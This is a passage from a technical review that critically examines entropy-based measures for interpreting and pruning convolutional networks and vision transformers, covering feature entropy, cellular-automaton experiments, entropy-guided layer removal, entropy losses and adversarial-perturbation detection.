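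Zhao and Zhang found the same fall in a trained ResNet34, where every layer had lower feature entropy than the matching layer of the untrained network. Within a residual block, however, entropy rose from the first convolution to the second, then fell after the shortcut added the block's input.

Feature entropy also fell during training, with a large drop in the first epoch, and closely followed the training loss. The selective rate fell over the same period, so some of the decline in entropy may come from maps that no longer had a birth time rather than from greater regularity. The published curves do not separate the two effects.

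For individual units, the evidence is strong in VGG16 and weak in ResNet34. Zhao and Zhang compared one trained unit in each network with randomly initialized ones:

| Measure | Trained unit | Random units, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature entropy, VGG16 | 1.87 | 2.87 (0.22) |
| Feature entropy, ResNet34 | 1.71 | 2.08 (0.29) |
| Class selectivity, ResNet34 | 0.47 | 0.02 (0.013) |
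| Share of zeros, ResNet34 | 4.79% | 1.17% (1.54%) |

In VGG16, the trained unit scores about 4.5 standard deviations below the random average. In ResNet34 it scores only 1.3 below, and if the random scores follow a bell curve, about one random unit in ten would score lower. The size of the maps may partly explain the difference. The last maps in ResNet34 are 7×7, which leaves only 21 possible edges and so fewer possible birth times.

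Class selectivity compares a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for the other classes. In ResNet34, it separates the trained unit from the random ones far more clearly than feature entropy does. Even the share of zero activations does slightly better than feature entropy.

Zhao and Zhang's main argument against such measures is that they depend on scale. Halving the filter weights in VGG16 left feature entropy at 1.87, since it depends only on the order of the activations, while class selectivity fell from 0.58 to 0.30. But class selectivity doesn't have to depend on scale. *Feature contamination* (2024) defines it as

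$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu}{|\mu_{max}| + |\mu| + \epsilon}$$

where μ_max is the highest class average, μ is the mean over all classes and ε is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Halving every activation halves the top and the bottom, so the result barely changes. The fall to 0.30 therefore suggests that Zhao and Zhang calculated selectivity in a way that depends on scale. It is not a weakness of class selectivity in general.

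### Better and worse networks

Zhao and Zhang also tested whether feature entropy, computed only on training images, could identify networks that generalize well. They trained four VGG16 models with test accuracies from 0.378 to 0.657. The models with higher test accuracy had lower feature entropy in the last convolutional layer.

They then trained models on data with deliberately corrupted labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing individual images. For ResNet34, the results were:

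| Corrupted labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| 20% | 0.982 | 0.382 |
| 40% | 0.991 | 0.229 |
| 60% | 0.995 | 0.102 |
| 80% | 0.991 | 0.036 |

Feature entropy rose gradually as test accuracy fell, and VGG16 behaved similarly. Training accuracy can't reveal poor generalization in these models because it is higher for those that generalize worst, so a measure that could detect the problem using only training images would be useful.

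There are two reasons for caution. Part of the rise comes from the selective-rate rule, which gives nearly silent units a value close to the maximum. A model can therefore have a high average because many of its units are silent for the chosen class, even if the layouts of its remaining maps are no more varied. There are also only four models, which would fall into the expected order by chance one time in 24.

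The measurements are fairly stable across sample sizes. Zhao and Zhang ranked VGG16's units by selective rate divided by entropy, which put consistent and frequently active units first. The top units from samples of 100 images agreed more than 90% of the time with those from a sample of 1,000. Average feature entropy also changed little between 100 and 1,300 images.

### Do the units with low entropy matter?

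Zhao and Zhang removed units from the last convolutional layer of VGG16 one at a time, by setting their outputs to zero, and tested the network on hognose snakes. Accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.09 after they removed the 17 highest-ranked of the 512 units. When they started with the lowest-ranked units instead, accuracy rose to 0.92 with 96% of the units gone, then fell sharply as they removed the last few.

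The first result is good evidence that the ranking finds units that are necessary for recognizing hognose snakes. The rise to 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because every test image showed a hognose snake. Removing the units that respond to other animals makes the network more likely to answer "hognose snake" to any image, and a network that always gave that answer would score 1.

In later tests Zhao and Zhang used balanced accuracy, which averages performance on the chosen class and on everything else. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it rose from 0.759 to 0.945 when they removed units in order of feature entropy. Ordering units by the L1 norm, which measures how strongly a unit responds to the class by adding up the sizes of its activations, did nearly as well at 0.928, and ordering them by class selectivity gave 0.917.

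None of this shows that the regular layout is specific to the class. Calculating feature entropy over 100 images from many classes would test this directly. If a unit scored as low on that mixture as on 100 images of snakes, its consistency would not be specific to snakes. Zhao and Zhang do not report this comparison.

### A hole in the graph is not a hole in the image

It is also unclear what the birth time measures. Each row is the same point in the graph as the column with the same number, such as row 3 and column 3, although nothing in the image connects them. The holes therefore have little to do with the visible shape of the activation.

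A solid 2×2 block of bright pixels in rows 1 and 2 and columns 3 and 4 gives the graph edges (1,3), (1,4), (2,3) and (2,4). These form a loop and therefore a hole, although the block has no gap in it. If the same block moves two columns to the left, the hole disappears, because two of its pixels lie on the diagonal and the other two give the single edge (1,2). A ring of eight bright pixels around a dark one, in rows and columns 1 to 3, has an obvious hole in the image, but its graph is a triangle, which step 3 fills in, leaving no hole.

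In their first paper, Zhao and Zhang list invariance to shifts as a merit of their method. This holds if the pattern moves equally far down and to the right, but not if it moves only horizontally, as the example of the block shows. A unit that reliably detects snakes could therefore have high feature entropy because the snakes lie in different parts of the photographs. A class could also score low because the object is centred in all its photographs.

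A cubical complex would preserve the geometry of the image, because it treats pixels as squares and joins those that touch. A hole is then a dark area surrounded by bright pixels. Zhao and Zhang tried this and found no birth time for almost 95% of images. Deep maps are small and mostly contain solid patches, so such holes are rare. The graph version provides enough birth times to work with, but they describe the order in which pairs of row and column numbers appear, which is hard to relate to anything the unit has detected.

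Other topological studies avoid the problem by treating each image's activations as one point and studying the cloud that many images form. According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), Naitzat and colleagues found that each class's cloud lost holes and separate pieces as it passed through the layers of fully connected networks. Wheeler and colleagues found that topological complexity could rise in the early layers and, in one architecture, in the last layers. *HOLE* (2025) ignores loops and tracks only how clusters merge, on the grounds that class differences appear mainly in the clusters.

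Entropy can also describe a layer's filters. In *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026) treated each 3×3 filter in a layer as a point whose nine coordinates are its weights. They joined points over growing distances, recorded how long each loop lasted, and took the entropy of the loops' shares of the total lifetime. This "persistent entropy" is near zero when one loop dominates. Edge detectors at every angle would form such a loop, because turning an edge far enough returns it to where it started.

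In a network trained on handwritten digits, the first layer settled on one dominant loop within a few hundred training steps. On CIFAR-10 this took more than ten times as long. The second layer instead spread out into several loops. Learning therefore lowered persistent entropy in the first layer and raised it in the second, so neither a fall nor a rise is a general sign of learning.

### Networks that learn a known rule

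With photographs, nobody knows exactly what a unit should learn. Gilpin (2020) avoided this difficulty in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* by training networks on tasks with a known rule. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each dead or alive, that all update at once. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. A cell's next state depends only on the 3×3 block centred on it, which has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. A rule is a table that assigns dead or alive to each pattern.

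Gilpin trained 2,560 networks on randomly generated rules. Each network began with a 3×3 convolution, followed by eleven 1×1 convolutions that combined channels without taking input from additional cells. Every layer had 100 units, and there was no downsampling. All the networks learned their rules perfectly.

He then recorded which units in each layer were on for each of the 512 inputs and calculated the entropy of these on/off patterns. The entropy is highest, at log₂ 512 or 9 bits, when every input produces a different pattern. Because he could test every possible input, he did not have to estimate the entropy from a sample. Estimating from a sample makes such measurements unreliable for photographs.

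The early layers had close to 9 bits of entropy and deeper layers had less, which means that different inputs more often share an activation pattern as depth increases. The map size stays the same, so it does not contribute to the drop.

Gilpin compared the curves with two ways of storing a rule. A network could match each input to its own template and keep 9 bits in every layer. Or it could merge inputs that lead to the same answer, halving the number of patterns at each layer, so that entropy would fall from 9 bits to 8, then 7 and so on. Networks with simple rules were closer to the second scheme, while those with complicated rules kept more patterns.

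He measured how complicated a rule is by applying it once to a random grid and taking the entropy of the 3×3 patterns in the result. A rule that kills every cell has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that turns half of the 512 inputs into living cells can reach 9 bits. This rule entropy correlated with the entropy of every layer, most strongly in the deeper ones. The results were nearly identical when he doubled the width and depth of the networks or changed the training method.

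This is probably the best evidence that entropy over inputs can reflect what a network has learned, because Gilpin could compare the entropy with an independent measure of the task. But the entropy mostly measures detail that the network has not discarded. The answer is either dead or alive, so the last hidden layer needs at most 1 bit. It needs none for the rule that kills every cell, yet the network trained on that rule still produced a different pattern across its layers for each of the 512 inputs. Gilpin attributes this to gradient-based training, which never merges the patterns in some early layers. Penalizing large weights, or randomly switching off units during training, lowered the total entropy.

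Unexpectedly, entropy in the final layer rose during training until it reached a plateau, and then entropy in the layer before it did the same. Fewer units were active as training went on, but they formed a greater variety of patterns. Entropy still fell with depth in the finished network. Feature entropy, by contrast, fell during training. The two results are compatible because feature entropy measures variation within one class of photographs, while Gilpin's measure covers every possible input.

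On/off patterns also leave out how strongly a unit responds. A unit that outputs the number of living neighbours is "on" whether the count is one or eight. The entropy of the patterns is therefore a lower bound on the entropy of the layer's full output, and a drop in pattern entropy does not prove that the layer lost information.

Later work on the Game of Life suggests that the high entropies reflect the size of Gilpin's networks as much as the rule. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, report that Springer and Kenyon in 2021 succeeded in 3 of 64 attempts to train a minimal ReLU network on the game. That network has three hidden units, so it can have at most eight on/off patterns, or 3 bits. Ahmed and Davis replaced ReLU with a quadratic activation function in a network of the same shape, with 34 trainable parameters, and succeeded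 in all 128 attempts. They did not measure entropy, but the rule clearly does not require 9 bits of patterns.

Even in this simple setting, entropy does not identify what the patterns represent. *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (2024) instead uses a decoder to turn a recurrent network's hidden activations into grids of cells. The network is trained to predict a later state of the Game of Life. Comparing the decoded grids with the true intermediate states shows whether the network works through the game step by step.

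### Entropy as a clue to the class

If the entropy of a unit's response helps a classifier name the object in an image, that entropy must contain some information about the class. Chaddad, Pedersoli and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Modeling Information Flow Through Deep Neural Networks*, using conditional entropy (CENT) features. Their theory concerns H(Y|C,F), the uncertainty about a filter's response Y once the class C and the filter F are known. They argue that training produces filters with low conditional entropy for the classes those filters are tuned to.

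A filter that gives the same response to every image has a conditional entropy of zero but cannot distinguish classes. Chaddad and colleagues' further claim that perfect classification is possible when this entropy is zero is therefore not generally true.

In the experiments, the filter responses for each image are sorted into a 256-bin histogram, and the histogram's entropy is calculated. This has to be ordinary histogram entropy because the class of a test image isn't known in advance. A random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees, then takes the entropies as input.

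They first trained a small three-dimensional convolutional network to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. With three entropies, one per layer, the forest reached an AUC of 93.6% (94.6% according to the abstract). AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. The network's own output had an AUC about 12 percentage points lower.

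The comparison favours the forest, though. Chaddad and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 198 scans and used the other 98 for five-fold cross-validation, so the forest learned from the labels of scans that the network had never trained on. Alzheimer's disease shrinks brain tissue and enlarges the fluid-filled spaces, which changes the mix of brightness values in a scan, so the entropy of the raw scan, or of random filters applied to it, might also work well. When they shuffled the labels randomly, performance dropped to chance, but no classifier can learn from meaningless labels, so this test does not show whether the filters had to be trained.

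A second experiment used a network already trained on ImageNet and 30 pictures of each of ten kinds of object outside its training classes, such as anchors, staplers and gramophones. A forest given 1,088 filter entropies did almost exactly as well as one given the network's 1,000 class scores. The most useful entropies came mainly from deeper layers and differed from one kind of object to another. This shows that the entropy of filter responses contains class information that a forest can use, although again there was no comparison with random filters. A filter helps the forest if its entropy differs between anchors and staplers, whichever is lower, so low entropy is not a sign of a useful filter.

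### Entropy over classes

Recent studies of individual units more often take entropy over the classes themselves. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for filters trained on CIFAR-10. For each filter f, it averages the activation over the map and over all images of a class c, then divides by the total for all ten classes to get a share p_f(c). The selectivity of the filter is

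$$s_f = 1 - \frac{H(p_f)}{\log 10}$$

A filter that responds equally to all ten classes scores 0, and one that responds only to ships scores 1. If it responds equally to ships and aeroplanes and to nothing else, it scores 0.70. Low entropy here means that the unit prefers certain classes, which feature entropy cannot show because it involves only one class at a time. However, averaging over the map discards where the filter responds, so a filter that responds to cats in one corner and equally strongly to dogs in another appears to have no preference between them.

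Similar measures are also used outside convolutional networks. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) uses one to find neurons in an audio model that respond to particular kinds of sound. It first excludes the neurons that are least often active, which reduces the problem of silent units that Zhao and Zhang's threshold addresses. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) applies entropy to 24,576 neurons in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that links pictures to text. It counts the features in the images that activate each neuron most strongly, and prioritises neurons with low entropy as more likely to be meaningful. This is a reasonable way to choose which neurons to examine, but it ignores images that activate a neuron moderately, and the neuron may behave quite differently on those.

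With thousands of units, some will look selective by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, derives the selectivity scores to expect when a neuron's activations are unrelated to the labels. This gives each neuron a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high by chance. The same method would work for convolutional units, and shuffling the image labels many times would provide a similar baseline without the derivation. A comparison with an untrained network would still be needed to separate learned selectivity from the selectivity of random filters.

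## Does success in pruning, training and fault detection make entropy a good diagnostic?

Researchers have used entropy to shrink networks, guide their training and detect tampered images. Several of these methods work well, but their success is weak evidence about representation, because a method can succeed even if entropy contributes little to it. The clearest exception is neuron-state entropy, where a value of zero has a provable consequence for how a layer computes, though not for what it represents.

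### Removing layers whose entropy does not fall

Muşat and Andonie used spatial entropy to look for redundant layers. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10, computed the entropy of every layer's saliency map, removed one layer where the entropy did not fall, and retrained the network. They repeated this until accuracy dropped noticeably.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 15.2 million | 89.55% |
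| VGG16, 4 layers removed | 9.3 million | 89.57% |
| VGG16, 8 layers removed | 2.1 million | 89.49% |
| VGG11, the smallest standard version | 9.8 million | 87.83% |

Removing eight of the 13 convolutions barely lowered accuracy, but removing a ninth lowered it significantly. On CIFAR-100, the smaller network was slightly more accurate than the full one (63.78% against 62.61%).

VGG16 is clearly much larger than these tasks require, but it is less clear that entropy identified the right layers to remove. Spatial entropy falls mainly at pooling and stays roughly level across convolutions, so the rule makes most convolutions candidates for removal, and choosing among them requires another criterion. The choice affected accuracy, which had fallen 2% after three removals when Muşat and Andonie started with the small early layers but held steady when they started with the large layers in the middle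 and at the end.

The final network has two convolutional layers with 64 channels and one each with 128, 256 and 512. Five of the eight removed layers therefore had 512 input and 512 output channels, and these five account for 90% of the saved parameters. Three of them worked on maps of only 2×2, where a 3×3 filter always covers four real values and five zeros of padding. VGG16 was designed for much larger photographs, and an engineer adapting it to 32×32 images might well cut these layers first without calculating entropy.

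The comparison with VGG11 doesn't settle the matter either. Muşat and Andonie found that VGG16's accuracy fell especially fast when they removed its second 64-channel convolution, probably because a 3×3 receptive field is too small to detect basic edges properly. VGG11 also has only one convolution before its first pooling step, so it may do worse for the same reason.

It would be more informative to remove eight convolutions at random, always sparing the first two, retrain the network, and repeat with different random choices. If most of the resulting networks also reached about 89.5%, entropy would have added nothing. Muşat and Andonie report no such random baseline and present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

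### Freezing layers whose entropy has settled

Muşat and Andonie (2022) froze layers during training, meaning they stopped updating those layers' weights. They froze a layer once its spatial entropy, averaged over the last five epochs, varied by less than a small threshold.

| Epoch | Frozen layers | Best accuracy, with freezing | Best accuracy, normal | Minutes, with freezing | Minutes, normal |
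|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 85.67% | 85.42% | 66 | 36 |
| 40 | 5 | 86.59% | 86.13% | 88 | 48 |
| 50 | 6 | 86.89% | 86.81% | 110 | 60 |
| 60 | 6 | 87.45% | 87.45% | 133 | 72 |

Freezing did not reduce accuracy, but training took 85% longer, presumably because computing the saliency maps and their entropies added more time than freezing saved. Muşat and Andonie acknowledge the overhead and say that speed was not their aim.

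The equal accuracy shows that these six layers could stop learning when they did, but not that their entropy was a good signal for when to stop. The frozen layers hold about 44% of the network's weights, so more than half kept training and may have compensated for the frozen ones. Freezing six other convolutions at the same epochs would show whether the choice of layers mattered.

The first, eighth and last convolutions were all frozen by epoch 30, though Muşat and Andonie also take the early freezing of the first as evidence that early layers learn fastest. The last convolution has 2×2 maps, so steady entropy there may be weak evidence about learning.

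### A zero with a proven meaning

Neuron-state entropy has a firmer basis. Liao, Quétu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Unstructured Pruning Reduce the Depth in Deep Neural Networks?*, count a ReLU unit as "on" wherever its value z before ReLU is positive, and as "off" elsewhere. With N images and M positions per map, the unit's share of "on" states and its entropy are

$$p = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{\text{images}}\ \sum_{\text{positions}} [z > 0], \qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

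The bracket equals 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit that outputs a 2×2 map for each image produces 12 values for three images. If nine of them are positive, p is 0.75 and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If all 12 are positive, or none are, the entropy is zero. A layer's entropy is the average over its units, so four units with entropies of 0.81, 1, 0 and 0 bits give a layer entropy of 0.45 bits.

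A unit that is always off outputs only zeros, so removing it changes nothing. A unit that is always on passes its values through ReLU unchanged, which makes it linear. If every unit in a layer is always on, the layer can merge with the next one. Suppose one layer computes 2x + 1, which is positive for every input in the dataset, and the next multiplies the result by 3 and subtracts 4. A single layer can compute the same result, 6x − 1.

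This is exact for the images in the sample, but a new image could make 2x + 1 negative, and ReLU would then set it to zero. High entropy also does not prove that a unit needs ReLU. A unit that is on in the top half of its map and off in the bottom half for every image has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. Yet each position in its map is always linear or always zero, whatever the image.

Zero entropy also does not show whether a unit carries information. A unit that is always on may pass along all the network's information about the class, while one that is always off passes along none, yet both have zero entropy. Because the formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, p is more informative than the entropy. Liao and colleagues state that they intend the measure to capture only how much a layer uses the nonlinearity of ReLU, not how much information flows through the layer.

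### Making networks shallower

The same research group has built three methods on this entropy. The first, EGP (Entropy Guided Pruning), removes individual weights with small absolute values, taking more from layers with low entropy. It scores each layer by multiplying its entropy by the average size of its remaining weights. It then divides the sum of all the scores by each layer's score and uses an exponential function to turn the results into shares of the weights to remove. If two layers score 0.1 and 0.3, about 94% of the removed weights come from the first.

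Quétu, Liao and Tartaglione (2024), in *The Simpler The Better*, introduced EASIER, which finds the layer with the lowest entropy, replaces its activation function with one that leaves values unchanged, retrains the network and repeats, without pruning weights. Liao, Quétu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Collapse Can be Induced by Unstructured Pruning*, refined EGP into NEPENTHE. NEPENTHE ignores values of exactly zero when counting states, since ReLU leaves them unchanged whether they count as on or off, and it stops pruning units that have already reached zero entropy.

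| Method | Network and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGP | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3 of 17 | 92.10% | 93.12% |
| EGP | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 5 of 17 | 41.88% | 37.44% |
| EASIER | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 8 of 15 | 93.50% | 93.61% |
| EASIER | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 of 17 | 92.47% | 92.10% |
| EASIER | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 12 of 35 | 93.65% | 93.16% |
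| NEPENTHE | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3 of 17 | 91.66% | 92.55% |
| NEPENTHE | ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 82 of 151 | 85.61% | 89.20% |
| NEPENTHE | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 3 of 17 | 68.20% | 62.15% |

The engineering results on CIFAR-10 are good. Removing eight layers from ResNet-18 with EASIER cut the time per prediction on one graphics card from 3.32 to 1.55 milliseconds. Harder tasks leave less room to remove layers. On ImageNet, NEPENTHE lowered accuracy by six percentage points, while ordinary pruning at its highest setting lowered it by less than two but removed no layers.

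These results provide little information about the networks before pruning, because the methods largely create the low entropy that they are used to find. In the unpruned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the lowest layer entropy was 0.647, so no layer was close to linear. Seven rounds of ordinary pruning brought the lowest down to 0.055, and no layer reached zero. NEPENTHE brought three layers to zero by its third round, but it directs most of the cuts at layers with low entropy, which tends to lower their entropy further.

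Liao and colleagues argue that pruning naturally lowers this entropy. Their supporting calculation models a neuron's value before ReLU, z, as the product of a random weight and a random input, both centred on zero. But in this model z is equally likely to be positive or negative at every level of pruning, so the entropy defined by its sign stays at 1 bit. The calculated entropy falls only because the neuron is counted as on when z exceeds a small positive threshold rather than zero.

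The measurements are also mixed. In Swin-T, a vision transformer, the lowest layer entropy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.03 to 0.055 over seven rounds of ordinary pruning, although most of the other low values fell. Where entropy does fall, one possible cause is that the methods do not prune bias terms. When a neuron has lost most of its weights, its output depends mainly on its bias, which has the same sign for every image.

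#### The same zero in working and broken networks

On VGG16, EGP forced a whole layer to be always off, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 10%, which is chance level. Quétu and colleagues explain that VGG16, unlike a ResNet, has no shortcuts to carry the signal around a dead layer. EASIER avoids this outcome because it makes layers linear instead of switching them off.

On Tiny ImageNet, NEPENTHE removed 12 of MobileNetV2's 35 layers after five rounds and raised accuracy from 45.86% to 47.92%. After one more round, 34 layers had zero entropy and accuracy was 0.5%, which is chance for 200 classes. Low neuron-state entropy therefore occurs in both the most successful version of this network and a version that no longer works.

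#### How much does entropy contribute?

NEPENTHE succeeds on CIFAR-10 in large part because the task does not need so many layers. Liao and colleagues took the ResNet-18 that NEPENTHE had shortened by three layers and trained it again from random weights. It reached 91.57%, almost the same as the full network's 91.66%. NEPENTHE's 92.55% is about a point higher, but ordinary pruning with repeated retraining reached 92.46% after the same number of rounds without removing any layers. The gain in accuracy therefore comes mostly from pruning and further training.

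Entropy may still help in choosing which layers to remove. In ResNet-18, removing the layer with the smallest sum of weights or gradients immediately reduced accuracy to chance. But the sum tends to be smallest in layers with few weights, which lie near the input, where removal does the most damage, so this baseline is easy to beat. Quétu and colleagues also compare EASIER with EGP and with Layer Folding, a method that learns which activation functions a network can do without. EASIER usually does better, but neither comparison tests it against linearizing layers at random and retraining the network just as carefully.

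### Training filters to respond in one place

Entropy can also be part of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) used such a loss in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* to make each filter in a network's top layers respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head.

For a filter with an n×n map, they define n² positive templates, one for each position where the part might be. Each template is highest at its position and falls with distance, becoming negative further away. One more template, negative everywhere, represents images of other animals. The loss rewards mutual information between the filter's maps X and the templates T, and it splits into three terms:

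$$\mathrm{Loss} = -H(T) + H(T'|X) + \sum_x p(T^+,x)\,H(T^+|X=x)$$

The first term is constant. The second is low when the map clearly shows whether the image belongs to the filter's category. (T′ records only whether the matching template is positive or negative.) The third contains the spatial entropy of a single map x, written H(T⁺|X=x). If q_μ is the probability that the part is at position μ, given that it is somewhere in the image, this entropy is

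$$-\sum_\mu q_\mu \log_2 q_\mu$$ (Zhang, Wu and Zhu leave out the minus sign in print.) If four positions fit equally well, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits.

They tested the filters on photographs in which people had marked the animals' body parts. Part interpretability is the share of images in which a filter's active area overlaps sufficiently with its best-matching part. Location instability is how much the distance between the filter's peak and landmarks such as the head varies from image to image. For VGG16, the results were:

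| Measure | Ordinary network | Interpretable network |
|---|---|---|
| Part interpretability, Pascal VOC | 0.495 | 0.770 |
| Location instability, ImageNet animals | 0.144 | 0.085 |
| Accuracy, one animal against the rest, Pascal VOC | 98.66% | 95.39% |
| Accuracy, six animals, Pascal VOC | 89.71% | 91.60% |

The filters localize body parts better, but several changes may be responsible. The network also multiplies every map by the template centred on its strongest activation, which removes activation elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues measure part interpretability after this masking, so the masking itself may produce some of the improvement. Location instability is more convincing evidence because it uses only the position of the peak, which the mask does not move. Zhang and colleagues also added a convolutional layer and the penalty on responses to other categories, and they did not test the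 spatial term alone.

They also did not check whether low spatial entropy identifies good part detectors in an ordinary network. They could have ranked the filters of the unmodified VGG16 by spatial entropy and tested whether those with the lowest values matched body parts best. Unlike training filters to have low entropy, this would directly test spatial entropy as a diagnostic.

### A network that lowered its entropy by cheating

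Peruzzo and colleagues did test their entropy loss separately. They add their entropy of connected patches to the loss of a vision transformer, to encourage attention maps with a few solid regions. They trained the transformer for 100 epochs on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 74.22% |
| With the entropy loss | 74.78% |
| With changes to the last block | 75.72% |
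| With both | 76.72% |

Removing a shortcut and a normalization step from the last block improved accuracy more on its own than the entropy loss did. With both changes in place, accuracy peaked at an entropy-loss weight of 0.01 and fell to 75.88% at 0.1, close to the result with no entropy loss.

In an earlier version of the loss, Peruzzo and colleagues computed the entropy after softmax, the function that turns a set of numbers into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Training then lengthened the vectors behind the attention map, which exaggerated the differences between positions until nearly all the attention fell on one patch. This drove the entropy toward zero, although the network had not learned to outline an object. Peruzzo and colleagues fixed the problem by computing the entropy before softmax.

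### Losses that push entropy in other directions

Some researchers use losses to raise entropy. Peer, Keulen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization*, measure how much a layer's outputs vary over a batch of images. If this batch entropy is zero, the layer produces the same output for every image, so it passes on no information about the image and the layers before it receive no useful training signal. They trained plain 500-layer networks, without shortcuts or normalization, by adding a term to the loss that keeps batch entropy up.

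Zero entropy has a clear meaning here too, because a layer with constant output blocks the signal, although in a ResNet the shortcut could still carry the signal past it. A positive value only means that something gets through, and random noise inside the layer would also produce one.

Meni and colleagues (2023, *Entropy-based Guidance of Deep Neural Networks for Accelerated Convergence and Improved Performance*) add loss terms that favour the patterns of layer-to-layer entropy change they associate with good networks. They report faster training and higher accuracy in image compression, classification and segmentation.

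For continuous values, entropy can change without any gain or loss of information. An invertible linear layer with weight matrix W changes the entropy by log₂|det W| bits, but the next layer could undo this change exactly.

### Why a better network does not validate the measure

Lower entropy is not always better. Zhang's and Peruzzo's groups got improvements by lowering an entropy, while Peer's group got them by raising one. These results are compatible because the first two entropies measure how one map is spread over positions, while the third measures variation over images. An ideal filter could have low spatial entropy in every image and still vary a great deal from image to image.

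Even for a single definition, a gain in accuracy does not show that the entropy measures what its name suggests. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, often improves accuracy too, but researchers don't generally treat the size of the weights as a description of what a network has learned. A penalty can help by making training more stable or by discouraging memorization. It can also change many properties of a network at once, any of which could explain the improvement.

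Training on a measure can also make it less trustworthy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In an ordinary transformer, an attention map confined to one patch might mean that the model has found a small object. If the model is trained to lower entropy, the same map might only reflect longer vectors.

The training results suggest that the property the loss rewards is compatible with good performance and sometimes improves it. Solid attention maps seem to help most when data are scarce. The full method of Peruzzo and colleagues raised accuracy from 35.3% to 64.65% on about 8,000 photographs of cars, but added only 0.9 points on all of ImageNet. This fits their view that the loss supplies an assumption about objects that a network would otherwise need many images to learn. These results are evidence about that assumption, but entropy measured in a network trained without the loss could still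 mean something else.

### Detecting tampered images

Fault detection comes closer to diagnosis, because researchers measure entropy in a network they have not trained to change it. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied patterns of small changes, each of which can make a classifier fail on many different images. They found that these patterns usually lead to abnormal entropy in the hidden layers, which they interpret as a sign that a few features dominate the prediction. They then trained networks to resist this dominance. In tests on seven networks, five datasets and five types of attack, this training made the attacks less successful while preserving accuracy on clean images.

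To calculate this kind of layer entropy, softmax converts a layer's activations a_i into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Softmax entropy depends on the scale of the activations. If four neurons have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the entropy is 1.37 bits. Doubling the activations to 0, 2, 4 and 6 lowers it to 0.66 bits, even though their proportions are the same and the next layer could cancel the change by halving its weights. Position entropy would not change, because it divides each activation by the total.

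Layer width matters even more. Softmax gives some probability even to neurons with zero activation, because e⁰ is 1. If one neuron has an activation of 5 and the rest have zero, the entropy is 2.66 bits out of a possible 6 in a layer of 64 neurons, but 11.80 out of a possible 12 in a layer of 4,096. The second value is close to that of a perfectly even spread, even though only one neuron is active. Dividing by the maximum does not correct this, because it gives 0.44 and 0.98.

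Softmax entropy plotted against depth therefore reflects the scale and width of the layers as well as concentration. Comparing clean and tampered images in the same layer of the same network avoids most of this problem because the width and weights are identical, but the scale of the activations can still differ. If a perturbation doubles every activation in a layer, the softmax entropy will usually fall even though each activation's share of the total is unchanged. To test whether concentration is what distinguishes the tampered images, one could rescale each image's activations to the same total before applying softmax, or check whether the strongest activation alone separates the two groups equally well.

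An alarm can be useful without that check if clean and tampered images have clearly different entropies. But a clean photograph with unusual content might also produce an abnormal value, and an attacker who knows about the alarm could design a perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the layer's entropy in the normal range. Peruzzo's transformer similarly reached zero entropy without outlining an object.

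## Are maps with low spatial entropy easier to understand?

Studies with people have produced conflicting results on whether maps with low spatial entropy are easier to understand, and they tested measures related to entropy rather than entropy itself. Low entropy might help because a person can look at the one spot in a photograph that a unit responds to and name what is there, such as an ear or a wheel, whereas it is harder to tell what matters when the unit responds to the whole picture.

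### Guessing which image activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the most direct test on convolutional networks. They studied 767 units from nine image models, seven of them convolutional. For each unit, online workers saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least, then picked which of two new images activates it more. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. Thirty people judged each unit, and the average score was around 80% when the examples were real photographs.

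The two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile, performance fell sharply. So the result doesn't mean that people understood 80% of what the units do.

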